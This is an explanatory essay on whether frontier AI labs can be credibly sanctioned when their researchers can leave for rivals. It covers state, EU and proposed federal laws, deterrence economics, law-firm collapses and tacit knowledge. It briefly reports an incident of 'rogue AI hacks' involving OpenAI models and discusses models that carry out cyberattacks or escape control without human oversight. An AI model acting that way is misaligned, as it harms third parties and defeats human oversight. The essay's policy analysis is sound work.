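# Can regulators credibly sanction a frontier AI lab whose staff can leave for a rival?

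## What regulators can do to a frontier AI lab today

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer questions and work through long tasks. A sanction is a penalty or restriction that a public authority imposes on a firm or person for breaking a rule or creating a danger. Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have passed safety laws for frontier labs.

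Suppose a lab promises in its published safety plan to test every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, then skips the tests to meet a release date. The regulator finds out, fines the lab and orders it to withdraw the model. Within a month, half of the research team has joined a competitor. Several of the people behind the decision have left the company that must pay the fine. The model is offline, but researchers who know how to build its successor are building one elsewhere, and the regulator may have done little more than strengthen a rival. An official who foresees this might hesitate to act, and a lab that counts on that hesitation has less reason to run the tests.

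Regulators use sanctions partly for deterrence, which means preventing a breach by making those who decide expect to lose more than they gain from it. If skipping the tests is worth $10 million to the lab and the regulator detects one such breach in ten, the penalty has to exceed $100 million before compliance pays. Sanctions can also work by incapacitation, which means preventing harm by making the activity impossible, whatever the decision-makers want. An order that takes a model offline does this for as long as it holds, whereas a lab that can afford a fine can carry on. Staff who leave can weaken either effect, because they may escape the penalty that should have deterred them or restart the activity that the order stopped.

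Deterrence also requires a credible threat, one that the regulator would still have reason to carry out after the breach. By then the harm may be done, and punishment has side effects: customers lose a service, employees lose income, a competitor gains ground, and a government department loses a supplier. The worse these effects are, the less reason a lab has to believe the threat, however high the statutory maximum. Current laws set only maximum penalties, and a regulator may have good reasons to stay far below them.

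### The laws and the main proposals

California moved first among the American states with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *At the Frontier*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). All three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A safety framework sets out how a lab assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has similar duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based.

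Congress has passed no equivalent. The main bill there is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is numbered H.R. 9925 according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has published a rival design in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*.

Most of these texts define a frontier model by compute, the chips and computing time used to train it. The usual threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or a hundred trillion trillion.

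| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who falls under it | Penalties and powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; penalties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Up to $1 million per violation, through a suit by the state Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers above $500 million in annual revenue | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones; registration |
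| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Published frameworks and incident reports; annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Model duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |
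| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with two higher tiers by revenue and spending | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders of 45 and 90 days; up to $10 million per day for breaching one, and prison if the breach is wilful |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint | Proposal | Developers above 10²⁶ operations that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year | Penalties; emergency halt or recall, which lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |

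### Money penalties

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. If the lab breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, the Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies only to labs with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum per violation is less than 0.2% of a lab's annual revenue. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The statute has no clause that makes each day of a continuing breach a new violation, so a long breach need not cost more than a short one, although the Attorney General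 might count several missing reports as separate violations.

SB 53 requires every developer above the compute threshold to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large developers, defined by revenue. Researchers who quit a sanctioned lab could start a company with investors' money, train a frontier model before earning any revenue, and face no penalty under SB 53 for ignoring both duties. New York also uses a revenue threshold. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation uses spending on training instead, so it would cover such a company once it began training at scale. The same blueprint acknowledges that compute is also a flawed measure, because only the largest training runs reach 10²⁶ operations and efficiency gains let developers get more capability from less compute.

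New York's law caps penalties for repeat violations at $3 million, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 announcement. Neither state's maximum seems likely to deter a company of this size by itself. Illinois's audit requirement may be a stronger deterrent. It is the first that any state has imposed on large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An outside auditor makes it more likely that someone will notice a breach, which has to happen before the state can penalize it.

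The first serious incident under California's SB 53, a hack involving OpenAI's models, came within months, but the law did not cover it. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. The hack seems to have been excluded because SB 53 counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to the theft of model weights, the numbers learned in training that let whoever holds them run the model. The FRONTIER Act drops this condition in both cases.

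Even so, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in August 2026 over what his office calls the Hugging Face incident, named after the company that hosts AI models for other developers. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta sued on 15 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the office's summary in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The lawsuit came about three months after Bonta announced the investigation, and any penalty would come later still, whereas half the team in the imagined case above had left within one month.

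Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a model provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a lab with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Under the EU's AI Act, duties for model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine providers began on 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These systems are applications in fields such as hiring and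 medical devices, so the delay gives a frontier lab no extra time to meet its duties as a model provider.

Few other governments outside the United States and China have anything comparable. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Of these, only the EU legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated, and almost every public body that evaluates models lacks the power to act on what it finds. The paper also cites the analyst Anton Leicht's view that even European enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The size of the fine doesn't resolve that doubt about credibility.

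Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that broke its reporting duties would owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation, so ninety days without a required audit could cost $90 million. The bill defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. Very large developers would also have to retain an outside verifier or face the same maximum daily penalty. Unlike SB 53, the bill would apply its basic penalty to every developer above the compute threshold, including a start-up with no revenue.

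### Orders to stop a model

SB 53 gives nobody the power to halt a model, but the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a limited power to do so. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can accept binding commitments instead. If the provider ignores a request, the Commission can fine it under the same 3% ceiling. The power covers only the European market, so a lab in San Francisco that withdrew its model from Europe could keep training the next one at home.

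The FRONTIER Act would also apply to research, since it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that the model conducts without meaningful human oversight.

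The procedure has two stages. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination by the Secretary and lapses within 45 days. The lab has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days and bears the burden of showing adequate evidence. A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with new findings each time. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds.

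Breaching either order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A lab that defied a provisional order for its full term would owe up to $450 million, and up to $1.35 billion if it then defied the first final order for its full term. Anyone who wilfully breached an order, or directed someone else to, would face a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison.

Other proposals differ mainly in how soon a judge must be involved. Under the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, senior officials could order an immediate halt or recall, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government petitioned a court, which would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published on 16 October 2026, the government could block a model only after showing a judge an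 imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill. Going to court first best protects a lab against a mistaken or politically motivated shutdown, but it is also the slowest approach, and a model that is already attacking other companies' systems may do its damage before the hearing.

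None of this is law. Obernolte and five other representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and Congress had not passed it by early December. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one. Three House members are preparing a competing bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would include civil penalties and a targeted emergency power. They have released an outline and are still taking advice on the wording (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

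The competing bills also differ on state law. The SAFE AI Act would set minimum requirements and let states impose stricter ones. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to this and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers matter to enforcement because labs are secretive and a regulator may have few other ways to learn of a breach. SB 53 forbids a lab to silence or punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

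### Licences and people

No US state or federal law in force requires a lab to hold an operating licence, and neither does the EU's AI Act, so regulators have no such licence to revoke. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up voluntary security assessments and ruled out compulsory licensing before release. The administration has still held models back. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to require licences for two of Anthropic's models, and Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that officials regularly prevent releases on criteria they do not specify. However, a lab needs an export licence only to send a product abroad or to foreign users, not to exist or to train models.

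The FRONTIER Act would license the outside verifiers that check the largest labs, but not the labs themselves. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licences and could revoke one if a verifier lost its independence or missed a serious failing. Large developers would instead register each year by filing a statement of their name, addresses, owners and contacts and paying a fee. Operating a frontier model without a current statement would cost a developer $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a year. The bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for refusing a properly completed statement, so the government would know who is building frontier models but could not use registration to decide who may build them.

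Regulators have even less power over individuals. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act lets an authority remove a lab's chief executive or impose an industry bar, which financial regulators use to forbid a person to work anywhere in a regulated industry. The EU fines the provider rather than its staff. Americans for Responsible Innovation would have each lab name an officer responsible for its safety framework, which would at least identify someone to hold to account. The FRONTIER Act's prison term is the only sanction in these texts that would still apply to a person who had left the lab, but it covers only wilful breach of an emergency order, so it would not apply to a manager who skipped a required test and then resigned.

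The same bill comes closest to addressing departures where it lists whom an emergency order binds: the lab, its affiliates, their successors and assigns, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. That would stop a lab from moving a forbidden project into a sister company, but the list does not include a researcher who simply takes a job at an unrelated competitor. The order would also extend to later models that developers train in substantial part on the forbidden model's outputs, weights or internal representations. It is unclear whether this clause could bind a rival that never worked with the lab, and it does not cover a model that the researcher helps to build from memory and experience without any of that material.

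## How staff departures change what a sanction costs, and to whom

When a regulator fines or closes a lab, its owners bear the loss first. Employees lose only if they hold shares or would struggle to match their pay elsewhere, and a researcher with a good offer from a competitor may even end up better off. Two inequalities make this easier to work through, one for a person inside the lab deciding whether to break a rule and one for the regulator who must later decide whether to carry out the threatened sanction. Both leave out a great deal, and the figures in the examples are invented unless they come from a named source.

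### Who inside the lab has something to lose

The threat of a sanction deters a decision-maker if

p × (s × ΔV + w − w′) > b

p is the chance the regulator imposes the sanction, s is the person's share of the firm, and ΔV is the value the firm loses. w is the person's current pay, and w′ is their best outside offer, including any make-whole payment, which replaces the pay or shares a recruit loses by leaving. b is the person's own gain from the breach. The bracket is the total the sanction would cost this person, which is the fall in the value of their shares plus any fall in pay.

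Suppose a lab is worth $100 billion and needs a licence to operate, though no current law requires one. Losing the licence would cut the lab's value by 60%. The founder owns 0.5% of the lab and could earn the same salary elsewhere. A researcher owns $1 million of shares and earns $1 million a year, and a rival offers $2 million for the first year, including the make-whole payment.

| | Founder | Researcher |
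|---|---|---|
| Value of shares before the sanction | $500 million | $1 million |
| Loss on shares | $300 million | $600,000 |
| Change in pay over the first year | None | Gain of $1 million |
| Overall result | Loss of $300 million | Gain of $400,000 |
| Expected result if p is 10% | Loss of $30 million | Gain of $40,000 |

If skipping a safety test would raise the lab's value by 1%, the founder would gain $5 million, so any chance of a sanction above one in sixty would deter the founder. Even a guaranteed sanction wouldn't deter the researcher, who would profit by moving to a rival. Better detection would only make that move more likely.

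The example assumes that the sanction prompts the offer. If the rival would have paid $2 million anyway, the researcher could have left earlier with the shares intact, so the sanction does cost $600,000. Rivals may bid more when they can hire a whole team at once, or less because many people are then looking for work in the same week.

The economic theory behind this comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968), which treats an offence as an ordinary choice. People commit it if they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. If p is the probability of being punished, Y the income from the offence, f the punishment in money and U the value a person puts on income, the expected value of offending is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y). For someone indifferent to risk, deterrence depends only on the product of p and f, so the state could save on policing by catching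 few offenders and fining them heavily. Becker preferred fines to prison where feasible, because a fine passes money from the offender to everyone else, while prison uses guards, buildings and the prisoner's time.

In Becker's model of crime, the offender bears the punishment, whereas at a lab a researcher may commit the breach and the shareholders may bear the punishment. Outside income also has a different effect. Better pay in lawful work reduces crime in Becker's model because it gives people a better alternative, but a researcher's outside offer weakens deterrence because it is still open after the breach and so insures the researcher against the punishment.

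If the founder decides to skip the test, the researcher's protection has little direct effect on deterrence. But Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, a study of how to punish corporations, argues that corporate crime mostly starts with lower and middle managers whose superiors set profit targets and don't ask how they meet them. Coffee imagines a manager who can secure a contract only by paying a bribe. The manager considers conviction three times as bad as dismissal, but puts the chance of conviction at 25% and the chance of dismissal for losing the contract at 75%. The expected losses are then equal, and a slightly higher chance of dismissal would make the bribe the better choice for the manager.

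A researcher whom a rival would hire has less reason to fear dismissal, so mobility can also make it easier to refuse an order to skip a test. Mobility weakens both the regulator's threat against the lab and the lab's threat against its staff. The net effect on safety depends on what the researcher already wanted to do, which the inequality leaves out.

Some economists would leave it to the firm to discipline its staff. They argue that a heavy enough fine gives the firm a reason to find and punish the employees responsible, and that the firm can do this more easily than the state. Coffee points out that Richard Posner's version of this argument assumes that employees fired for misconduct can't find equivalent work. This assumption is doubtful where several labs compete for the same few researchers, although a rival might still avoid someone whose misconduct had become public.

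The 2012 failure of the law firm Dewey & LeBoeuf suggests who suffers when a firm disappears and its senior people are in demand. Granato (2026), in *After the “Partner Run”*, traced the careers of 1,575 lawyers from Dewey and its main competitors. Just after the collapse, about 80% of Dewey's partners were still partners or counsel at large firms, but only about half of its associates, the junior lawyers, still had associate jobs at one. The partners had been closer to the scandal around Dewey's management, according to Granato's summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023). By 2022 the careers of former Dewey lawyers looked much like those of their peers, so the harm to the associates seems to have been mostly temporary. However, the collapse wasn't a regulatory penalty. The finding that Dewey lawyers suffered little stigma also leaves out the firm's core management, so a lab's top leaders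 might fare worse.

### Why a larger fine may not help

A regulator might respond to these gaps by raising the fine, but any amount beyond the firm's wealth adds nothing to the threat. Coffee calls this the deterrence trap. In his example, a company with $10 million in total wealth can gain $1 million from an offence and has an 8% chance of getting caught. The fine would have to exceed $12.5 million to outweigh the gain, but the company has only $10 million to lose. Prison could still deter an individual in the same position, but a corporation can't be imprisoned.

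Current and proposed fines for frontier labs are far below that limit. A developer that defied a first final order under the FRONTIER Act could owe $1.35 billion, which is 1.35% of the value of the imagined $100 billion lab. But a lab's wealth is less secure than a manufacturer's, because part of it depends on the expectation that its researchers will stay. A fine leaves a manufacturer's factory in place, but if it drives a lab's researchers away, the lab has less wealth to pay with.

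Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzes how a limit on what a party can lose affects safety. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability just like one that creates $30,000, since either would take everything they have. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can't lose more than it has. Such parties engage in too much risky activity and may also take too little care.

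Suppose the person with $30,000 can spend $2,000 on a precaution that cuts the chance of the accident from 10% to 5%. The precaution prevents $5,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But under strict liability, where whoever causes the harm pays for it regardless of how careful they were, the precaution saves the person only 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, so a self-interested person won't buy it. Under a negligence rule, someone who takes proper care pays nothing. Spending $2,000 on the precaution now avoids an expected loss of 10% of $30,000, or $3,000, so the person buys it. Shavell proves more generally that under a negligence rule, the level of assets at which people begin to take proper care is lower than the harm they could do.

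A rule that penalises a lab for skipping a promised test works more like negligence than strict liability, because the lab can avoid the penalty entirely by running the test. This is mildly encouraging for frontier AI laws, since the penalty only has to make running the test cheaper than skipping it, even if that is less than the full cost of a catastrophe.

Shavell's defendant is hard to penalize because they have too little money. A researcher with an outside offer has plenty, but a penalty on the former employer takes only the part held in its shares. Some of Shavell's remedies would therefore not reach the researcher. Making the lab hold more assets or buy insurance puts more of the lab's money at stake but none of the researcher's. Criminal liability could reach the researcher, although Shavell notes that punishments such as prison are costly to impose.

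Shavell's remedies, a minimum-assets rule and compulsory insurance, fit better if the researchers leave to found a start-up with few assets. The rule would ensure that the new firm had something to lose, and insurance would give it a premium to pay. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that both can improve decisions about risk but may also shut out firms that ought to operate. Insurance tends to improve care only when the insurer can observe how careful the firm is, which would be difficult at a lab that keeps its research secret.

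### Whether the regulator would carry out the threat

So far p has been a fixed number. In practice it combines the chance that the regulator discovers the breach with the chance that it then acts. A regulator that has discovered a breach still has reason to stop the activity if

H × (1 − r) > C

H is the harm that society would avoid if the activity stopped everywhere. The relocated share, r, is the fraction of the activity that resumes at other firms. C is the collateral harm that the sanction does to customers, staff, competition or the state. Suppose H is 100 units and C is 40. If half of the activity resumes elsewhere, the sanction prevents 50 units of harm and causes 40, so the threat is credible. If 70% resumes, the sanction prevents only 30 units, and the regulator does better to back down. The threat stops being credible when r reaches 1 − C/H, which is 60% here.

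The researchers' mobility can also protect the founder, who stands to lose $300 million and has no better offer to offset the loss. If everyone at the lab can see that r is 70%, they have little reason to expect the regulator to act, so p falls towards zero and the founder's expected loss falls too. For deterrence, this may matter more than the researchers' own escape from punishment, because the founder has more power over whether the tests go ahead.

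The inequality assumes that the activity is equally dangerous everywhere. If the rival halves the danger by running the tests that the first lab skipped, 70% relocation leaves 35 units of harm, so the sanction prevents 65 units and is worth its cost of 40. If the work is twice as dangerous at the rival, the relocated share causes 140 units of harm, more than the 100 the regulator set out to stop. It therefore matters whether the same regulator supervises the rival. Researchers who move between two labs in San Francisco remain under the same state and federal rules, but a move abroad may take them outside those rules.

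Collateral cost also changes with r, sometimes in the regulator's favour. Coffee traces how the burden of a corporate fine spreads from shareholders to creditors, then to workers who lose their jobs and customers who pay higher prices. When a lab's staff and business move to a rival, laid-off researchers find work and customers find another model. If this cuts C from 40 to 25, the threat is credible again even at 70%, since 30 exceeds 25. Other costs may rise, especially if a single competitor takes over most of the market or the government has to replace a model that its agencies rely on.

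A regulator may also impose a sanction that does more harm than good in one case so that other labs believe its next threat. In the 70% example the shortfall is 10 units, so the regulator should go ahead if it expects the warning to prevent more than 10 units of harm at other labs. This motive is strongest when the regulator expects to deal with the same few companies for years, as it would in frontier AI. It is weaker for an official who will leave office before the benefits arrive.

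Officials and judges seem to hold back when a punishment would hurt bystanders. Becker acknowledged that courts may be unwilling to convict if penalties are very high. Coffee reports that in the 1950s price-fixing case against American makers of electrical equipment, the average corporate fine was only $16,550, and General Electric's fine of $437,500 was 0.1% of its total profit. Between 1967 and 1970, the Justice Department asked for the maximum of $50,000 per count in fewer than a third of the antitrust cases it won. Coffee attributes such restraint partly to knowing that innocent people would bear the penalty. This evidence supports his view only loosely, because fines this small were unlikely to threaten many jobs.

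### When staff threaten to leave

The possibility that staff will leave can influence the regulator before anyone does. Hart and Moore (1994), in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, study an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money but can't make a binding promise to keep working on the project. Suppose the project will earn $100 with the entrepreneur and $40 without. An entrepreneur who owes $80 can threaten to quit, and an investor with no better option will settle for little more than $40. An investor who foresees this won't lend much more than $40. In the model, the possibility that the entrepreneur will quit limits the debt at every date, because the investor can take over the project but can't make the entrepreneur keep working on it.

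A regulator faces a similar problem when it makes demands of a lab whose main asset is its people. It can fine the company or switch off a model, but it can't compel the researchers to keep working there. If they say they will all leave for a competitor unless the regulator drops the sanction, they may raise r from 50% to 70%, which would remove the regulator's reason to act. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which showed that such a threat can work against a company's own board.

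Unlike an investor, who needs the project to continue to get paid, a regulator trying to stop dangerous work may be quite content for the researchers to quit. Their threat to leave gives them leverage over that regulator only if they would resume the work elsewhere or if their departure would seriously harm others.

Hart and Moore's entrepreneur also acts alone, whereas hundreds of researchers would have to leave a lab together. Each would prefer to keep their shares while colleagues resign. A rival can make a joint departure much easier by offering everyone jobs at once, especially if it promises to replace the shares they give up. The regulator's best response may be to make the rival less attractive, for example by imposing the same restriction on any firm that takes over the project.

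Workers without other options can also stop a sanction. Coffee describes how a company facing a $25 million fine might warn politicians, unions and local newspapers that it will have to close plants, and let them put pressure on the court. In a real case from 1979, the closure of a plant with 1,500 workers led the Federal Trade Commission to accept an outcome it had already obtained an injunction to prevent. Those workers had influence because losing their jobs would hurt them badly. Elite AI researchers have influence because they can easily find other jobs, so a regulator can give less weight to their hardship. Less mobile staff at the same lab, such as those in offices or data centres, may deserve more sympathy.

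### When departures bring down the lab

A sanction can also set off more departures than the regulator intended. In *Why Law Firms Collapse*, Morley reviewed 37 failures of large law firms since 1988 and found that many were still profitable when they closed. Morley attributes the collapses to partner runs, which resemble bank runs. When a senior partner leaves and takes clients along, the firm's rent and debts stay the same, so profits fall. The remaining partners are paid from those profits, so they have more reason to leave, and each departure makes staying worse for the rest.

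In data on 16 of these firms, about 11% of partners left in the last six months, and almost 16% in the last year. These are probably underestimates, because the database records a move only when the partner appears at the new firm. Departing partners also withdraw the money they invested. The law firm Howrey paid more than $113 million to former partners in 2010, its last full year, when its revenue was $262 million. Morley (2019) explains that a collapse can begin even when it will leave the partners worse off, because nobody wants to be the last to leave.

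The same mechanism could multiply the effect of a fine on a lab. If a $600 million fine led 100 of a lab's 2,500 researchers to resign, and each departure prompted another 0.8 on average, the total would be 100 + 80 + 64 and so on, or 500 people, a fifth of the research staff. If each departure prompted one more, all the researchers would eventually leave. If losing a fifth of the researchers cut the lab's value by a fifth, owners of a $100 billion company would lose $20 billion on top of the fine. A founder with a 0.5% stake would lose $3 million through the fine and another $100 million through the departures.

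A run like this should frighten the owners, because it would turn a fine of 0.6% of the lab's value into a loss of more than 20%. It also gives the regulator a reason to hesitate, since a sanction meant only to penalise the lab might destroy it, as happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after prosecutors indicted it in 2002. Customers would then lose their supplier and rivals would gain the staff, so C and r would both rise. The owners know this and may conclude that the regulator won't risk even a modest fine. The possibility of a run deters them more if they think the regulator would accept these consequences.

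Most labs are probably less fragile than law firms. Law partners are paid a share of the profits, while lab employees receive salaries that can continue through a bad year. Morley notes that Uber kept operating while losing billions of dollars a year, and that almost all of Chrysler's employees stayed when it went bankrupt. The law firm Slater and Gordon survived about two years of talks with its creditors, which Morley attributes to its ownership by outside investors. A later version, *Why Law Firms Collapse* (2022), claims more cautiously that law firms are fragile "in part" because partners own them.

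OpenAI and Anthropic have outside investors, who can sell their shares but can't demand their capital back as a departing law partner can. A departing researcher leaves the model weights and computing power behind, so the lab can keep selling its existing models for a while. A law firm loses income at once when partners leave, because they take their clients with them.

On the other hand, labs pay their researchers partly in shares, so researchers have some of the same reasons as law firm partners to follow colleagues out. Friendship and shared research interests may also lead them to follow, particularly if a respected team leader goes first. A lab that relies on new investment to pay for computing could run short of money if departures scare investors away. The effect would resemble that of the withdrawals that drained Howrey, even though no shareholder had taken money out.

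A standard answer to sanctions that are too drastic to use is to build up to them gradually. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argued that regulators should combine persuasion with sanctions. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* explains that in their enforcement pyramid, the regulator begins with discussion and appeals to responsibility and keeps coercion as a last resort. A company that cooperates stays at the bottom, while one that resists faces a slightly tougher measure each time, which the regulator can threaten more credibly than immediate closure. The EU's AI Act has some of this structure, since the Commission can start with a dialogue.

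Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* cites a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime as part of the evidence that regulators can succeed by starting with warnings and gradually escalating to harsher sanctions. At a frontier lab, though, a moderate fine could do almost as much damage as closure if many staff left in response, so the steps between a warning and the harshest sanction may be less distinct than they appear. Gradual escalation also gives researchers time to leave, and would be too slow when a model is already causing serious harm.

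The approach also assumes that the regulator keeps dealing with the same organisation and can respond to its record. If half of a lab's team moves to a competitor after the second warning, the competitor has no record to justify a tougher response, and the regulator has to start again with persuasion. The regulator could avoid this by tracking the project and its leaders as well as the company. Small early sanctions still have an advantage if they drive fewer people away. In the example above, a measure that led only ten researchers to resign would cost the lab fifty in all, and the regulator could see how the staff reacted before going further.

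## What knowledge leaves with staff and what stays behind

A researcher who moves to another lab brings memory and skill, but no files, chips or models. How much of the old work resumes there depends on what the researcher remembers and what the new lab already has. The relocated share, r, could therefore be much smaller than the share of staff who leave, or larger if the few people who matter most all go to a well-equipped rival.

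### What a person can lawfully take

| Part of a lab's capability | Can it lawfully leave with a person? | What the new employer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Research judgement: a sense of which experiments are worth running | Yes | Compute to run them |
| Knowledge of what failed | Mostly, although trade-secret law may protect some of it | Very little |
| Training recipes: the mix of data, the settings and the order of steps | General principles yes, confidential details usually no | Compute, and engineers to adapt the recipe |
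| Code | No | Time to write its own |
| Training data | No | Money to collect or buy its own |
| Model weights | No | A new training run |
| Compute | No | Chips or a cloud contract |
| Customers | Contracts stay, but customers may switch | A product that works |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides frontier model development into engineering (code, infrastructure and supervising training) and research. Most of what engineers produce stays on the lab's computers, but what researchers learn is harder for a lab to keep, especially negative results it never publishes.

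Suppose one research idea in ten works at full scale, and a proper test of each costs $5 million. A lab starting from nothing would spend $50 million on average to find an idea that works. A recruit who remembers which idea worked at their old lab would save the new employer $45 million of that without handing over any documents.

Small tests are much cheaper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, to develop. Almost any start-up could afford that. But many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so a lab has to spend far more to find out which to keep. Scher's source for this is a 2025 interview with Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who both worked at Google then and had left by August 2026.

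Some of this knowledge would fit in a short memo. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and said the redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If a few paragraphs could help a competitor, hiring an employee who has read them could too.

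### Why written instructions are often not enough

Other knowledge is tacit, meaning skill and judgement that people cannot fully write down and that they pass on mainly by working together. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example that people can recognise a friend's face among thousands of strangers but can't explain how.

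In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. The design was in print, but no laboratory got one to work from publications alone. Those that succeeded had personal contact with someone who had already built one, and even that didn't always help. The people who had a working laser could not list everything that made it work, because they did not know which details mattered.

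In a later case, the delay lasted about twenty years. Physicists in Moscow had measured how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses, but Western laboratories could not reproduce the result until a group in Glasgow did so after working alongside one of the Russians, as Collins recounts in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001).

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) applied the same idea to nuclear weapons, drawing partly on interviews with weapons designers. The Manhattan Project took about three years to reach its first test. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but needed four years from the start of its crash programme in 1945. Britain took more than five years from its decision to build a bomb in January 1947, even though several of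 its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the ability to design nuclear weapons could fade, even if the documents survived.

These delays had other causes too. Britain and the Soviet Union had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which they would have had to do even with help from experienced designers. AI labs similarly need compute, however much their new hires know.

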